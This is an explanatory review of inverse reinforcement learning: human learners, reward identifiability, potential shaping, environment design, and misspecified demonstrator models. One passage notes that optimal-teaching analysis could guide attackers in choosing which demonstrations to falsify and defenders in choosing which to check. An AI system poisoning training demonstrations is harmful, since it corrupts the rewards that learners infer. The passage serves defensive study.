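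The participants couldn't tell how much the method had helped them. Their ratings of their own understanding did not differ significantly between the groups. In the skateboard game, people who received tests and corrections but no further demonstrations found the teaching less usable than people who received no tests did. Several of them asked for more demonstrations to clear up their confusion. Letting people request demonstrations may help. Peizhu Qian and Vaibhav Unhelkar (2022) found that combining demonstrations chosen by the program with ones chosen by the person gave the best results.

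*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, a thesis by Rithika Narayan, tried two other classroom techniques with the same delivery and skateboard games. During the tests between lessons, one group explained its predictions in writing. Another group saw a common wrong route, explained the error and corrected it. A control group only predicted the route. Of the 39 participants, 30 returned a day or so later for a second final test.

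Neither technique had a significant effect on accuracy, reward lost or the change between the two final tests. The thesis's abstract still reports better retention, but the differences in averages behind that claim could easily be due to chance, since only eight to twelve people per group returned.

The written explanations are more useful, because people gave them while they were learning, not only at the end. Two coders classified 363 of them, with moderate agreement. The most common type described rewards and costs, and 15 of the 25 people who gave explanations used it most often. These people generally predicted the robot's routes better than the others, but only two people mainly imitated, which is too few to compare the two approaches properly.

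People therefore seem to reason about rewards more in these grid games than in the HIV simulator. Lage and colleagues suggest that familiarity with the setting matters. The instructions may matter too, since participants in the 2021 studies learned from the tutorials that the robot's score depended on particular features. Seeing more demonstrations may also help. Of the comments that the coders classified in the 2021 studies, 32% resembled IRL when people saw two or three demonstrations per game, and 68% when they saw five.

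### Comparisons and written summaries

People sometimes need to know how an agent has changed, for instance after giving it feedback. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) compares ways of showing the old and new policies side by side. In an online study, demonstrations chosen to contrast the two policies clearly helped people judge the update more accurately and generalise better to the agent's behaviour elsewhere. They also counteracted people's default assumption that feedback always improves an agent.

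A language model can also describe an agent's behaviour in words. In *From Actions to Words*, Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026) used one to write summaries of an agent's goals, exploration style and decision patterns. (This is Sahar Admoni, not the Henny Admoni who worked with Lee.) In a large user study, 75.5% of participants preferred these summaries to demonstration-based explanations. A written summary can state a goal outright, so readers don't need to make the inference that most people failed to make on Lage's grid. But people's preferences are a poor guide to how well they understand. In the 2021 study, people found the clearer pictures more puzzling even though they did better on the hardest tests, and in the 2024 study, the people who had learned most did not feel they understood more.

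## What a single environment cannot reveal

A learner that sees a perfect demonstrator act in every state still cannot work out the demonstrator's reward. On the six-cell grid, knowing the full policy only narrows the reward weights to the behavioural equivalence class w0 ≤ 0 and w1 ≤ 2.539w0. If a white cell has a reward of −1, a grey cell's could be −3, −4 or −4,000, because the agent goes around it in each case. More demonstrations would only repeat moves the learner already knows.

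This ambiguity remains even though the learner has only two weights to find. If every move can have its own reward, many more rewards fit the same behaviour. Some differ only by potential shaping, which Andrew Ng and colleagues described in 1999.

### Rewards that cancel out

Give each state any number Φ(s), called its potential, and set it to zero wherever a trip ends. Then let the reward depend on the state, the action and the next state, and add a term for the change in potential:

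R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a whole trajectory, the added terms come to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) that follows, and the same happens at every later step. Only −Φ(s₀) is left, because the term at the far end shrinks to zero. Every trajectory from the same starting state therefore gains or loses the same amount, which gives

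Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

The Q-values of all actions in a state shift by the same amount, so the best action stays the best and the gaps between actions don't change. An optimal agent therefore behaves as before, and so does a Boltzmann-rational one, whose choices depend only on those gaps. Kang gives a short proof that the same holds for maximum causal entropy. Adding a constant to every Q-value in a state adds the same constant to the state's soft value, log Σ exp(Q), so the choice probabilities stay the same.

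For example, let Φ be 30 for the bottom middle cell of the grid and zero elsewhere. The agent gets an extra 27 for entering that cell and loses 30 for leaving it. If it leaves on the next step, that loss is discounted to 0.9 × 30 = 27 at the time of entry, so the visit brings no net gain. An agent that starts in the cell loses 30 whichever way it leaves. If it bumps into the wall forever instead, it loses 3 per step, which also adds up to 30 after discounting. No demonstration on this grid could show whether the agent has this preference.

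### What a policy does identify

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly what remains unknown when the demonstrator maximises return plus entropy. Take its policy π and choose any function v that assigns a value to each state. Then exactly one reward makes π the best policy and v its value function:

R(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)].

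The policy determines the first term, and the rest is potential shaping with the sign of Φ reversed. Counting unknowns gives the same answer. Five states and four actions give 20 unknown rewards. The policy supplies 15 independent numbers, since the four probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves five unknowns, one value per state. Behaviour reveals how much better one action is than another, but not how much of that advantage is immediate reward and how much comes from the states the action leads to.

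In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) let the reward depend on the next state as well. This adds another ambiguity, because reward can move between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's expected reward. If an action has two equally likely outcomes, for example, rewarding one with 10 and the other with 0 leads to the same behaviour as rewarding both with 5. Skalse and colleagues prove that Boltzmann-rational and entropy-maximising policies determine the reward up to this redistribution and potential shaping.

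An optimal policy reveals much less. A reward fits it if there is any function Ψ for which

E[R(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] = Ψ(s) for every optimal action, and < Ψ(s) for every other action.

With five states and one optimal action in each, we can choose the five values of Ψ freely and make the 15 rejected actions worse by any amount without changing which actions are optimal. A demonstrator who makes mistakes can therefore be more informative than a perfect one, since the frequency of each mistake shows how much worse that action is than the optimal one, but only if the learner knows exactly how the mistakes arise. If an optimal demonstrator never visits some states, its trajectories reveal almost nothing about the rewards there.

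Econometricians usually remove the ambiguity by assuming that they know the reward of one "anchor" action in every state. In John Rust's 1987 study of bus maintenance, the anchor was replacing the engine. Call this action a₀. The value of each state must then satisfy

V(s) = R(s, a₀) + γE[V(s′) | s, a₀] − log π(a₀ | s),

which has only one solution, and all the other rewards follow from it. Kang sets the anchor's reward to zero and calls this a normalisation, not a restriction. That is fair for behaviour in the observed environment, because some potential always brings the anchor's reward to zero. But if the anchor's true reward is not zero, the learner recovers a shaped version of the true reward, which may give wrong predictions elsewhere.

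### When the ambiguity matters

Potential shaping does no harm in the environment where the learner saw the demonstrations. It changes the return of every policy by the same amount, so the policy loss is zero. Skalse and colleagues make the more general point that ambiguity is harmless if all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same result in the intended use.

A reward recovered from an optimal demonstrator is less safe to use if the learner cannot plan perfectly. Under the true weights (−1, −4), crossing the grey cell from the top right has a return of −5.41, better than the −10 for bumping into the wall forever. Under (−1, −40), crossing has a return of −37.81, so bumping forever is better. Both sets of weights make the detour optimal, but a planner that failed to find the detour would choose differently under each.

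Larger problems arise when the environment changes. Suppose the agent with the shaped reward plans with a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.9. On the detour from the top right, the bonus for entering the bottom middle cell no longer cancels the penalty for leaving it. Going around now has a return of −5.95, compared with −5.70 for crossing the grey cell, so the agent crosses. Under the true reward, going around would still be better by 1.18. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows with a similar example that a large enough potential can reverse the agent's choice after any change in the discount factor, however small.

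A change in dynamics can do more damage. If the learner's rewards depend only on the state and action, shaping gives the agent 27 for pressing left in the bottom right cell, because in the original environment that leads to the bottom middle cell. If a wall is then added between these two cells, pressing left no longer moves the agent but still earns 27, so the agent pushes against the wall forever. Its true return is −10, whereas going up and crossing the grey cell would give −5.87. A reward that also depends on the cell reached would avoid this error. Skalse and Abate prove that shaping in this form is safe under any dynamics if the discount factor stays the same.

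Rewards that depend on the next state can instead be redistributed among an action's possible outcomes without changing its expected reward. Skalse and Abate describe a slippery grid on which a move to the right ends up to the right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One agent might get 1 for each outcome, while another might lose 1 for landing directly to the right and get 2 for each diagonal. Both expect to earn 1 by moving right, so they behave identically. If the floor stops being slippery, the first agent still earns 1 by moving right, but the second loses 1 and so avoids the move. Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen wherever the dynamics differ. For any expected rewards we choose for the actions there, some reward function produces them under the new dynamics and still fits the old behaviour perfectly.

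These worst cases require a reward that can take any value for each transition. Two colour weights, for example, could not represent a bonus for entering one particular cell. Restricting the reward to a few features removes most of these failures, as long as the true reward satisfies the restriction.

### How another environment helps

Even with only two weights, demonstrations on the six-cell grid set no upper limit on the penalty for a grey cell, because the agent goes around it however large the penalty is. If we lengthen the detour from four moves to eight, going around has a return of −6.13, so an agent with weights (−1, −4) crosses the grey cell. The penalty for grey must therefore be at most 4.80 times the penalty for white. With a six-move detour, the same agent goes around, which raises the lower limit on this ratio from 2.54 to 3.79. A learner that had seen only the original grid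 might believe the ratio is 40, and would lose 0.72 by taking the eight-move detour.

The same idea works for rewards without features. Cao and colleagues prove that two discount factors, or two sufficiently different environments, are enough to recover an entropy-maximising agent's reward up to a constant. Each environment gives an expression for the same reward, so the two expressions must be equal:

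log π₁(a | s) + v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s′)] = log π₂(a | s) + v₂(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s′)].

With five states and four actions, this gives 20 equations for ten unknown values. The equations can never fully determine these values, because adding a constant to every reward raises all of them without changing behaviour. This applies to tasks that never end. On the grid, an agent rewarded at every step would avoid finishing. If the equations determine everything else, the learner recovers the reward up to that constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also considers three environments, and pairs that differ only in their discount factor.

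The environments have to differ in a way that matters for the reward. For example, a chess piece that must move one square horizontally or vertically at every step lands on a black square every other step whatever it does, so its behaviour cannot show whether it gets a bonus for black squares. A larger board would not change this, but a board on which the piece may stay where it is would reveal the bonus immediately.

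Larian and colleagues prove a related result for rewards that are linear in the features. In each environment, the differences in feature counts between all possible pairs of trajectories span a set of directions. If environment 2 has a direction that environment 1 lacks, then some wrong reward fits all possible feedback from environment 1 but conflicts with feedback from environment 2.

The proof constructs such a reward in three steps.

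1. Find a direction u in the space of weights that is at right angles to every feature difference in environment 1, but not to all of those in environment 2.
2. Add a multiple of u to the true weights. This changes no comparison between trajectories in environment 1, because u contributes zero to each of them.
3. Make the multiple large enough to reverse a comparison in environment 2.

For example, if mud and shade always occur on the same squares in environment 1, the learner can find only their combined penalty. To find each penalty, it needs an environment where they occur separately.

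Larian and colleagues illustrate the theorem with two small grids of white and grey cells, where demonstrations on one grid leave more rewards feasible than demonstrations on the other. But trajectories on a two-colour grid normally differ in both directions, so the theorem's condition does not hold there. The ambiguity comes from limits that are too loose, as with the grey cell and its short detour. Unlimited comparisons in the same environment could tighten those limits, but they could never separate mud from shade. Across 200 random layouts, the feasible set varied widely in size and was typically larger when more cells were grey.

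### Choosing environments without knowing the reward

A learner that can change its surroundings can look for an environment that would expose its errors. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose choosing the environment T that achieves the

maximum over T of (minimum over π of E[Loss(R, π, T)]),

where the expectation is over the rewards that the learner still considers possible. In other words, the learner finds the best policy it could follow in each environment given its uncertainty, and asks for a demonstration where even that policy has the highest expected loss.

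Suppose a learner believes that the penalty for a grey square is either 3 or 10 times that for a white one, with equal probability. On the original grid it should go around in both cases, so its expected loss is zero. With the eight-move detour, it should cross if the ratio is 3 and go around if the ratio is 10. Going around is the safer choice, with an expected loss of 0.81. The learner therefore asks for a demonstration on this grid, which shows which ratio is correct. The rule also avoids impossible environments, because all policies do equally well there and the expected loss is zero.

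Kleine Buening and colleagues first tested the rule in a maze with three goals and several strips of lava. The learner could move obstacles, but not goals or lava. It saw two demonstrations in each maze it chose. After three mazes it had located all three goals and most of the lava. A learner that stayed in one maze found only the nearest goal, since the demonstrator had no reason to go further. Placing obstacles at random also worked poorly and sometimes blocked every route to a goal.

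For larger problems they used adversarial IRL (AIRL), which trains a neural network to distinguish the demonstrator's moves from the learner's. AIRL learns a reward for each state and a separate shaping term, in the hope that the reward will transfer. Kang shows that this separation is reliable only if the true reward depends on the state alone, transitions are deterministic and sufficiently connected, and training reaches its exact optimum.

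Each method learned from 50 demonstrations of a task, either all in one environment or spread over five to ten. The table gives average scores in ten new environments, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 100. The last three columns are for simulated robots, with the robot's body and the strength of gravity varying between environments.

| Method | Maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer |
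|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL, one environment | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 |
| AIRL, random environments | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 |
| AIRL, chosen environments | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 |
| Copying the actions, one environment | 22 | −6 | −14 | 130 |

Learning from several environments helped with all three robots. The evidence for choosing them carefully is weaker. Chosen environments had the higher average on two tasks and random ones on the other two, and none of the differences was large compared with the variation between runs. Copying the demonstrator's actions failed on three tasks but beat every form of IRL on Swimmer, where those actions worked well whatever the body or gravity.

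More demonstrations did not make up for a lack of variety in the environments. In the maze task, AIRL barely improved with more demonstrations from a single environment. When a new environment was chosen after every five demonstrations, its score rose steadily, reaching about 65 after 25 demonstrations.

### Why comparisons can reveal more than demonstrations

Other kinds of feedback can also narrow the feasible reward set within a single environment. Besides demonstrations and comparisons, Larian and colleagues consider two of them:

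- In a correction, a person replaces the robot's trajectory with a better one from the same starting state.
- In an emergency stop, a person halts the robot, which implies that staying put is better than carrying on.

If the person makes no mistakes, a correction or a stop gives only one half-space constraint on the reward, as a comparison does. With five pieces of feedback of each kind, demonstrations narrowed the feasible set most, followed by comparisons, corrections and stops. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed it most, followed by corrections, demonstrations and stops.

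The six-cell grid shows how this reversal happens. One demonstration from the top right reveals everything that demonstrations can in this grid, and it sets no upper limit on the penalty for grey. Comparisons between bad trips can set one. Under the true weights, crossing the grey cell (−5.41) is worse than bumping into the wall twice and then going around (−5.22), but better than bumping into it three times first (−5.70). These two comparisons alone put the penalty for grey between 3.79 and 4.32 times the penalty for white.

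Corrections can also rank bad trajectories, but only those that start in the same state. Stops are the most limited, because they compare a trajectory only with a shortened version of itself and provide no information about features absent from that trajectory.

Comparisons may need a lot of data to overtake demonstrations. Larian and colleagues tried budgets from 1 to 20 on one two-colour grid, with randomly chosen feedback. Demonstrations left the smallest set at every budget, and comparisons came close only at budgets of about 15 or more. Comparisons therefore overtake demonstrations only in the analysis of unlimited data. A teacher who picks comparisons deliberately, like the two above, could presumably overtake demonstrations with much less data.

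Skalse and colleagues find that comparisons can in principle reveal even more if people make mistakes in a known way. If the chance of choosing the worse option depends on the difference in return through the Boltzmann formula, a learner can use the error rate to infer the size of the difference as well as its direction. With unlimited comparisons between all possible pieces of trajectories, including single transitions, the learner could recover the exact reward of every possible transition. Comparisons between whole trajectories from the usual starting states would still leave some ambiguity from shaping.

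### Teaching across several environments

Hierarchical SCOT (HSCOT), by Larian and colleagues, selects both environments and feedback. The teacher knows the true weights and has a collection of training environments that share the same features.

1. For each environment, list the half-spaces that its possible feedback would give. Merge the lists and remove duplicates.
2. Repeatedly pick the environment that offers the most half-spaces not yet covered, until the chosen environments offer all of them.
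3. Within those environments, repeatedly pick the piece of feedback that covers the most remaining half-spaces, until none remain.

The teacher uses as few environments as it can, then tries to minimise the amount of feedback. This makes sense if setting up a new environment takes much more effort than giving another demonstration in an existing one. HSCOT's published steps remove only duplicate half-spaces, while SCOT also removes redundant ones, so HSCOT may use more feedback than the learner needs.

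The tests used 50 six-by-six gridworlds and 50 lava mazes. In the mazes, the reward had four features: distance to the goal, standing on lava, standing next to lava, and a small penalty per step. Larian and colleagues held out 20% of the environments from the teacher and repeated the procedure ten times. The learner inferred its reward with Abbeel and Ng's maximum-margin method. For comparison, a uniform teacher drew the same amount of feedback at random across the training environments.

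In the gridworlds, learners taught by HSCOT had zero policy loss on the held-out layouts with every type of feedback. In the lava mazes their loss was close to zero. Uniform teaching left a substantial loss in the gridworlds and some loss in the mazes, and it covered only a small fraction of the half-spaces. HSCOT also used fewer environments on average:

| Feedback | Gridworld, HSCOT | Gridworld, uniform | Lava, HSCOT | Lava, uniform |
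|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.3 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| Corrections | 6.9 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Comparisons | 6.3 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| Stops | 5.8 | 6.9 | 12.0 | 15.0 |

The numbers of environments are too similar to explain the difference in loss, so the teacher's choice of environments and feedback must have mattered more. A uniform teacher that picks among 40 training environments rarely picks the same one twice, so its average of 5.2 environments implies a budget of only about five or six demonstrations. It is impressive that so few were enough for HSCOT, but the test doesn't show how quickly random teaching would catch up with a larger budget. It also doesn't include a teacher that chooses only the environments or only the feedback, which would show how much each choice contributes.

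The type of feedback also affected the results. In one full set of 50 lava mazes, HSCOT reached an average loss of zero with demonstrations, comparisons or corrections, but 0.188 with stops. But stops worked better than comparisons when the teacher chose at random in the mazes. People stop a robot just before it enters lava, which reveals the largest penalty. Two random trajectories seldom differ in whether they touch lava, so comparing them seldom reveals that penalty.

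All these environments are small and deterministic, with rewards that are linear in known features and feedback that contains no errors. The held-out layouts came from the same generator as the training ones, so the tests don't show whether the learned rewards would transfer to a different kind of environment. HSCOT's teacher, like SCOT's, must know the true reward and the dynamics, and it needs the dynamics of every training environment. A designer who doesn't know the reward would have to choose environments based on the learner's uncertainty, as Kleine Buening and colleagues do.

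## When the demonstrator is not what the learner assumes

A learner can rule out the true reward if it assumes that an ordinary demonstrator is a teacher, or that the demonstrator never makes mistakes.

On the six-cell grid, one careless trip across the grey cell from the top right can mislead a learner that assumes the trip is optimal. The learner concludes that the penalty for a grey cell is at most 2.539 times the penalty for a white one, which excludes the true weights (−1, −4). If it then crosses the grey cell from the top right, its policy loss from that start is 1.31. If it settles on weights that penalize grey less than white, it also crosses from the bottom middle and the bottom right, and its average policy loss over the five starting cells is 1.29.

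Later evidence cannot correct this error. If the demonstrator next makes the correct trip from the top right, the learner also infers that w1 ≤ 2.539w0, so w1 must equal 2.539w0 and the two routes are equally good. This conclusion fits the data, so the learner gets no sign that one trip was a mistake. As with tied actions, the remaining set has no area, so the volume method would treat the learner as certain.

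A minimal teaching set is especially sensitive to errors because it contains no repeated demonstrations that could outweigh a mistaken one. Brown and Niekum suggest that optimal teaching could give insight into how to design and defend against attacks that poison demonstrations. Knowing which demonstrations are most informative helps an attacker choose which to falsify and a defender choose which to check.

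### What a more tolerant learner gives up

A learner that assumes a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator never rules out the true weights. The table compares the true weights with the rival weights (−1, −2), under which crossing is best, using only the first move from the top right.

| β | One slip favours the rival by | One correct move favours the truth by | Correct moves needed to outweigh one slip | Correct moves needed for 99 to 1, with no slips |
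|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 677 to 1 | 12 to 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | about 510,000 to 1 | 129 to 1 | 3 | 1 |

Two or three correct moves are enough to outweigh the slip, but at β = 1 the learner needs eight correct moves to become as confident as an exact learner is after one. To protect against slips, a teacher therefore has to repeat the decisive demonstration. At β = 5, a teacher who expects one slip must show five correct moves to leave the learner with odds of 99 to 1.

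Repeating the demonstration helps only if the mistakes are occasional. A demonstrator who believes the bottom row is closed will cross the grey cell every time. At β = 1, five such crossings favour the rival by 400 to 1, and further trips make the learner more confident in the wrong answer.

### Which departures each model tolerates

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) work out how far a demonstrator can depart from the learner's behavioural model before the inference fails. They represent a behavioural model as a function from rewards to policies. The learner assumes that the demonstrator follows f, but the demonstrator follows g. With unlimited data, the learner sees the policy g(R) for the true reward R and picks some reward R̂ for which f(R̂) = g(R). The model f is robust to g if every such R̂ is equivalent to R.

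Two reward functions can be equivalent in a weaker or a stronger sense. The weaker standard requires them to have the same optimal policies, while the stronger requires them to rank all policies in the same order. The stronger standard matters if the learner may end up choosing between imperfect policies.

| Learner's assumption | Departures that leave the optimal policies right | Departures that leave the whole ranking right |
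|---|---|---|
| Optimal demonstrator | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational demonstrator | Any, if the optimal actions are the likeliest in every state | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong weight on entropy |

The Boltzmann model does well by the weaker standard because it assumes that the demonstrator's most likely actions are the ones with the highest Q-value. The learner therefore infers a reward under which the demonstrator's most frequent actions are optimal. If those actions really are optimal, the learner gets every optimal policy right, however the demonstrator distributes its mistakes. An entropy-seeking agent can prefer a suboptimal action, as it did next to the terminal cell, so this argument does not apply to a learner that assumes such an agent.

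The guarantee requires a reward that reproduces the observed probabilities exactly, and with only two colour weights such a reward may not exist. This is why a learner with β = 1 could favour (−2, −4) over (−1, −4) after watching a perfect trip. The proof also assumes that the demonstrator takes every action with nonzero probability, although Skalse and Abate expect most sensible algorithms to work without this assumption.

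### Small errors in the model, large errors in the reward

Equivalence is a blunt standard, since it treats a nearly correct reward and a completely wrong one alike. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the error instead. Subtracting one reward from the other would be misleading, because R and 100R are far apart but rank all policies identically, while 0.001R and −0.001R are close together but rank them in opposite orders. Their distance, called STARC, takes three steps:

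1. For each reward, consider all the versions that differ from it only by potential shaping or by redistribution among an action's possible outcomes, and take the smallest.
2. Scale the result to length 1.
3. Take half the straight-line distance between the two results.

The distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. It also limits the harm from using the wrong reward. The worst-case loss, as a share of the difference in return between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the distance. (The paper equates a distance of 0.5 with rewards that are nearly at right angles. By its own formula, rewards at right angles are about 0.71 apart, and 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees.)

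By this measure, no model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward can guarantee a small error when the observed policy is slightly wrong. An agent with very weak preferences acts almost at random, and so does an agent with equally weak but opposite preferences, so a tiny change in the observed policy can make one look like the other. Requiring rewards to have a minimum size does not help, because adding a large shaping term can meet the requirement without affecting behaviour. The problem is less worrying for a demonstrator with clear preferences, whose behaviour is far from random.

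A wrong discount factor causes a different problem, because potential shaping cancels out only at the discount factor it was built for. In an example adapted from Skalse and Abate, a driver can go straight to work, which earns 1, or via a café, which earns nothing. The driver's discount factor is 0.9, but the learner thinks it is 0.88. Now consider a rival reward that also gives 1 for the direct route, but −88 for driving to the café and +100 for driving on from there. With a discount factor of 0.88, the trip via the café is worth

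−88 + 0.88 × 100 = 0,

so the rival predicts the same behaviour as the true reward, and the learner cannot tell them apart. With the driver's actual discount factor, the trip via the café is worth −88 + 90 = 2 under the rival, which makes it better than going straight to work.

The 2024 paper proves that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct reward, contrary to what Skalse and Abate presumed in their 2023 paper. For any model that potential shaping does not affect, including all three standard ones, the distance between the learned reward and the true one can be 0.5 or more, however small the error in the discount factor. This holds whenever actions make some difference to what happens next.

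The same holds when the learner is wrong about the environment's dynamics, because different ways of dividing reward among an action's outcomes can give the same expected reward under the learner's beliefs but not under the true probabilities. For example, if the learner believes that two outcomes are equally likely, it may infer rewards of −9 and 11, for an expected reward of 1. If the first outcome's probability is actually 0.6, the expected reward is −1.

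These results describe the worst case over all possible rewards, and restricting the reward to a few features can again avoid many of the failures. On the six-cell grid, a learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.89 instead of 0.9 infers that the penalty for grey is at least 2.50 times the penalty for white, when the correct bound is 2.54.

Experiments are more encouraging than the worst case. In their longer analysis, Skalse and Abate describe work by Lawrence Chan and colleagues (2021), who tested IRL with many models of human bias from psychology. A wrong model could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but making the model more accurate reduced them. Other researchers have built models of people who discount the future hyperbolically (at a rate that falls with delay) or who avoid risk. Each of these models is more realistic than perfect rationality in one respect, but none captures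 everything that connects a person's goals to their actions.

### Why behaviour cannot separate goals from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a learner cannot infer both the demonstrator's reward and their biases from behaviour alone. They describe a person as a pair: a reward R and a planner p, a function that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, bias and irrationality. Even if the learner knows the person's whole policy π, it can only conclude that p(R) = π.

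Every reward satisfies this equation with some planner. For the agent that goes around the grey cell, the possible explanations include:

- it dislikes grey and plans well;
- it likes grey and plans as badly as possible, always choosing what is worst by its own reward;
- it wants nothing and follows this policy regardless;
- it gets a reward of 1 for whatever this policy does in each state, and looks only one step ahead.

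Observing the demonstrator in more environments does not help, because an agent that plans as well as possible for one reward behaves the same in every environment as an agent that plans as badly as possible for the opposite reward. Without some assumption about the planner, the learner also cannot limit its losses effectively. For any policy it follows, some reward would make it lose at least half as much as the worst policy could lose under any reward.

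When theories fit the data equally well, the usual practice is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A program that produces the simplest pair of planner p and reward R that fits the policy can also produce the policy itself, by applying p to R. A few more lines can turn that policy into the explanation that the agent wants nothing and follows the policy regardless, so this explanation is at most slightly more complex than the simplest one. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner also takes only a few more lines, so an agent with the opposite goals and the opposite competence is about as simple as the original.

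They also argue that the explanation we would consider reasonable is probably much more complex than these degenerate ones, because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision, and the policy does not contain this information. In one experiment they cite, thinking of an irrelevant number changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. This claim about complexity is a conjecture, but the main conclusion does not depend on it, since a learner that prefers simplicity would still have no reason to favour a goal over its opposite.

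An online post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, compares the problem to choosing between two scientific theories that make identical predictions. No data can change their relative probability, and either works equally well for prediction. But the choice matters for a robot that acts on the inferred goal. A robot that believed the agent liked grey would take the agent there.

IRL may still work despite this result, because a small assumption can break the tie. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because these concern what people want or what counts as rational, which observation alone cannot settle. People often agree when they attribute goals and mistakes to each other, so they must share some of these assumptions. For example, a learner might assume that people choose the better of two simple options more often than the worse one, which excludes the agent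 that plans as badly as possible.

Other kinds of data can also help. If the demonstrator says, "I crossed the grey cell by mistake," a learner that assumes such statements are usually true can discount that trip. The statement is also behaviour, so the learner still needs an assumption to interpret it, but an assumption about honesty may be easier to defend than a full model of human planning.

### Options the demonstrator did not have

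A demonstrator can also mislead a learner even when choosing sensibly. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they don't notice a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

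The robot is wrong about the choice set, the options that the person could have chosen. The Boltzmann formula divides by a sum over this set, so a robot that knows β exactly can still misjudge what a choice reveals. On the six-cell grid, a demonstrator who thinks the bottom row is closed has no detour to reject, so crossing the grey cell gives no evidence about whether it is better or worse than a detour.

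Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors in four 20-by-20 grids with lava. They drew the person's choice set and the robot's assumed one at random, 24 times for each type of error. Regret here is how much less return the robot gets than a robot that knows the correct choice set, so it can be negative.

| Best option open to the person? | Robot's assumed set | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves out some of the person's options | 0.04 |
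| Yes | Adds options the person lacks | −0.04 |
| Yes | Does both | −0.001 |
| No | Adds options the person lacks | 0.228 |
| No | Does both | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero for every type of error, so most errors did not change what the robot did. A single case with a regret of 24.7 accounts for half of the worst average, which makes that average imprecise. But it is clear how such cases arise. Suppose the person has two bad routes and picks the one with slightly less lava. If the robot wrongly assumes that the person could have taken several better routes, and leaves out the other bad one, the person's choice looks like the worst available. The robot then infers that the person wants long trips through lava.

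Freedman and colleagues prove why the first two averages cancel exactly. If the person would make the same choice from either set, swapping the person's set with the robot's reverses the sign of the regret, so the expected regret is zero when both arrangements are equally likely.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err toward assuming a large choice set, which makes the worst type of error less likely. But this can also fail, as in the peanut example, where the robot goes wrong because it assumes too many options. The robot's set was again too large in another of their tests. The simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot also considered one that avoided the lava and never reached the goal, and the robot's regret was 0.666. A designer who suspects that people overlook good options would do better to ask them what they considered.

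### Several imperfect demonstrators

If a designer can say how bad a demonstrator might be, the learner doesn't need a model of how the mistakes arise. Kim and colleagues attach a declared bound ε to each demonstrator, which is the most return that the demonstrator could be losing. The learner keeps every reward R for which

(best possible return under R) − (demonstrator's return under R) ≤ ε,

and then takes the intersection of these sets over all demonstrators. When ε is zero, this is the ordinary feasible reward set.

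On the six-cell grid, the penalty for white is fixed at 1 to set the scale, and g is the penalty for grey. Crossing from the top right loses 0.9g − 2.285 compared with going around. If a demonstrator crosses and has a declared bound of 1.4 on its loss, then g is at most 4.09, which is consistent with the true value of 4. A second demonstrator, who goes around and has a bound of zero, narrows g to between 2.54 and 4.09. Perfect demonstrations on this grid could never have set an upper limit on g, so the mistake adds information once the learner knows how large it can be.

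Kim and colleagues prove two conditions under which the intersection comes close to the feasible reward set of an unobserved optimal demonstrator. They define the gap as the largest loss that any remaining reward would assign to this demonstrator, and use it to measure what remains to be learned.

One condition is that a mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally. Each demonstrator divides its discounted time among state-action pairs. If some weighted average of these divisions differs from the optimal division by a total of 0.1, and the demonstrators' bounds have a weighted average of 0.05, the gap is at most 0.15.

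The other condition requires coverage of the task, and all the demonstrators may be poor. Take any wrong reward R̃, meaning one that assigns the optimal demonstrator a loss above δ. The data must include a demonstrator k who exposes it, in comparison with some correct reward R′:

- Under R′, the loss of demonstrator k is within δ of the declared bound.
- Changing from R′ to R̃ raises the optimal demonstrator's return by more than it raises k's.

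The loss of k under R̃ is then the sum of three parts: the optimal demonstrator's loss under R̃, which is above δ; the difference between the two increases in return, which is positive; and k's loss under R′, which is at least ε − δ. The total exceeds ε, so the learner can discard R̃. If the data let the learner discard every wrong reward in this way, the gap is at most δ.

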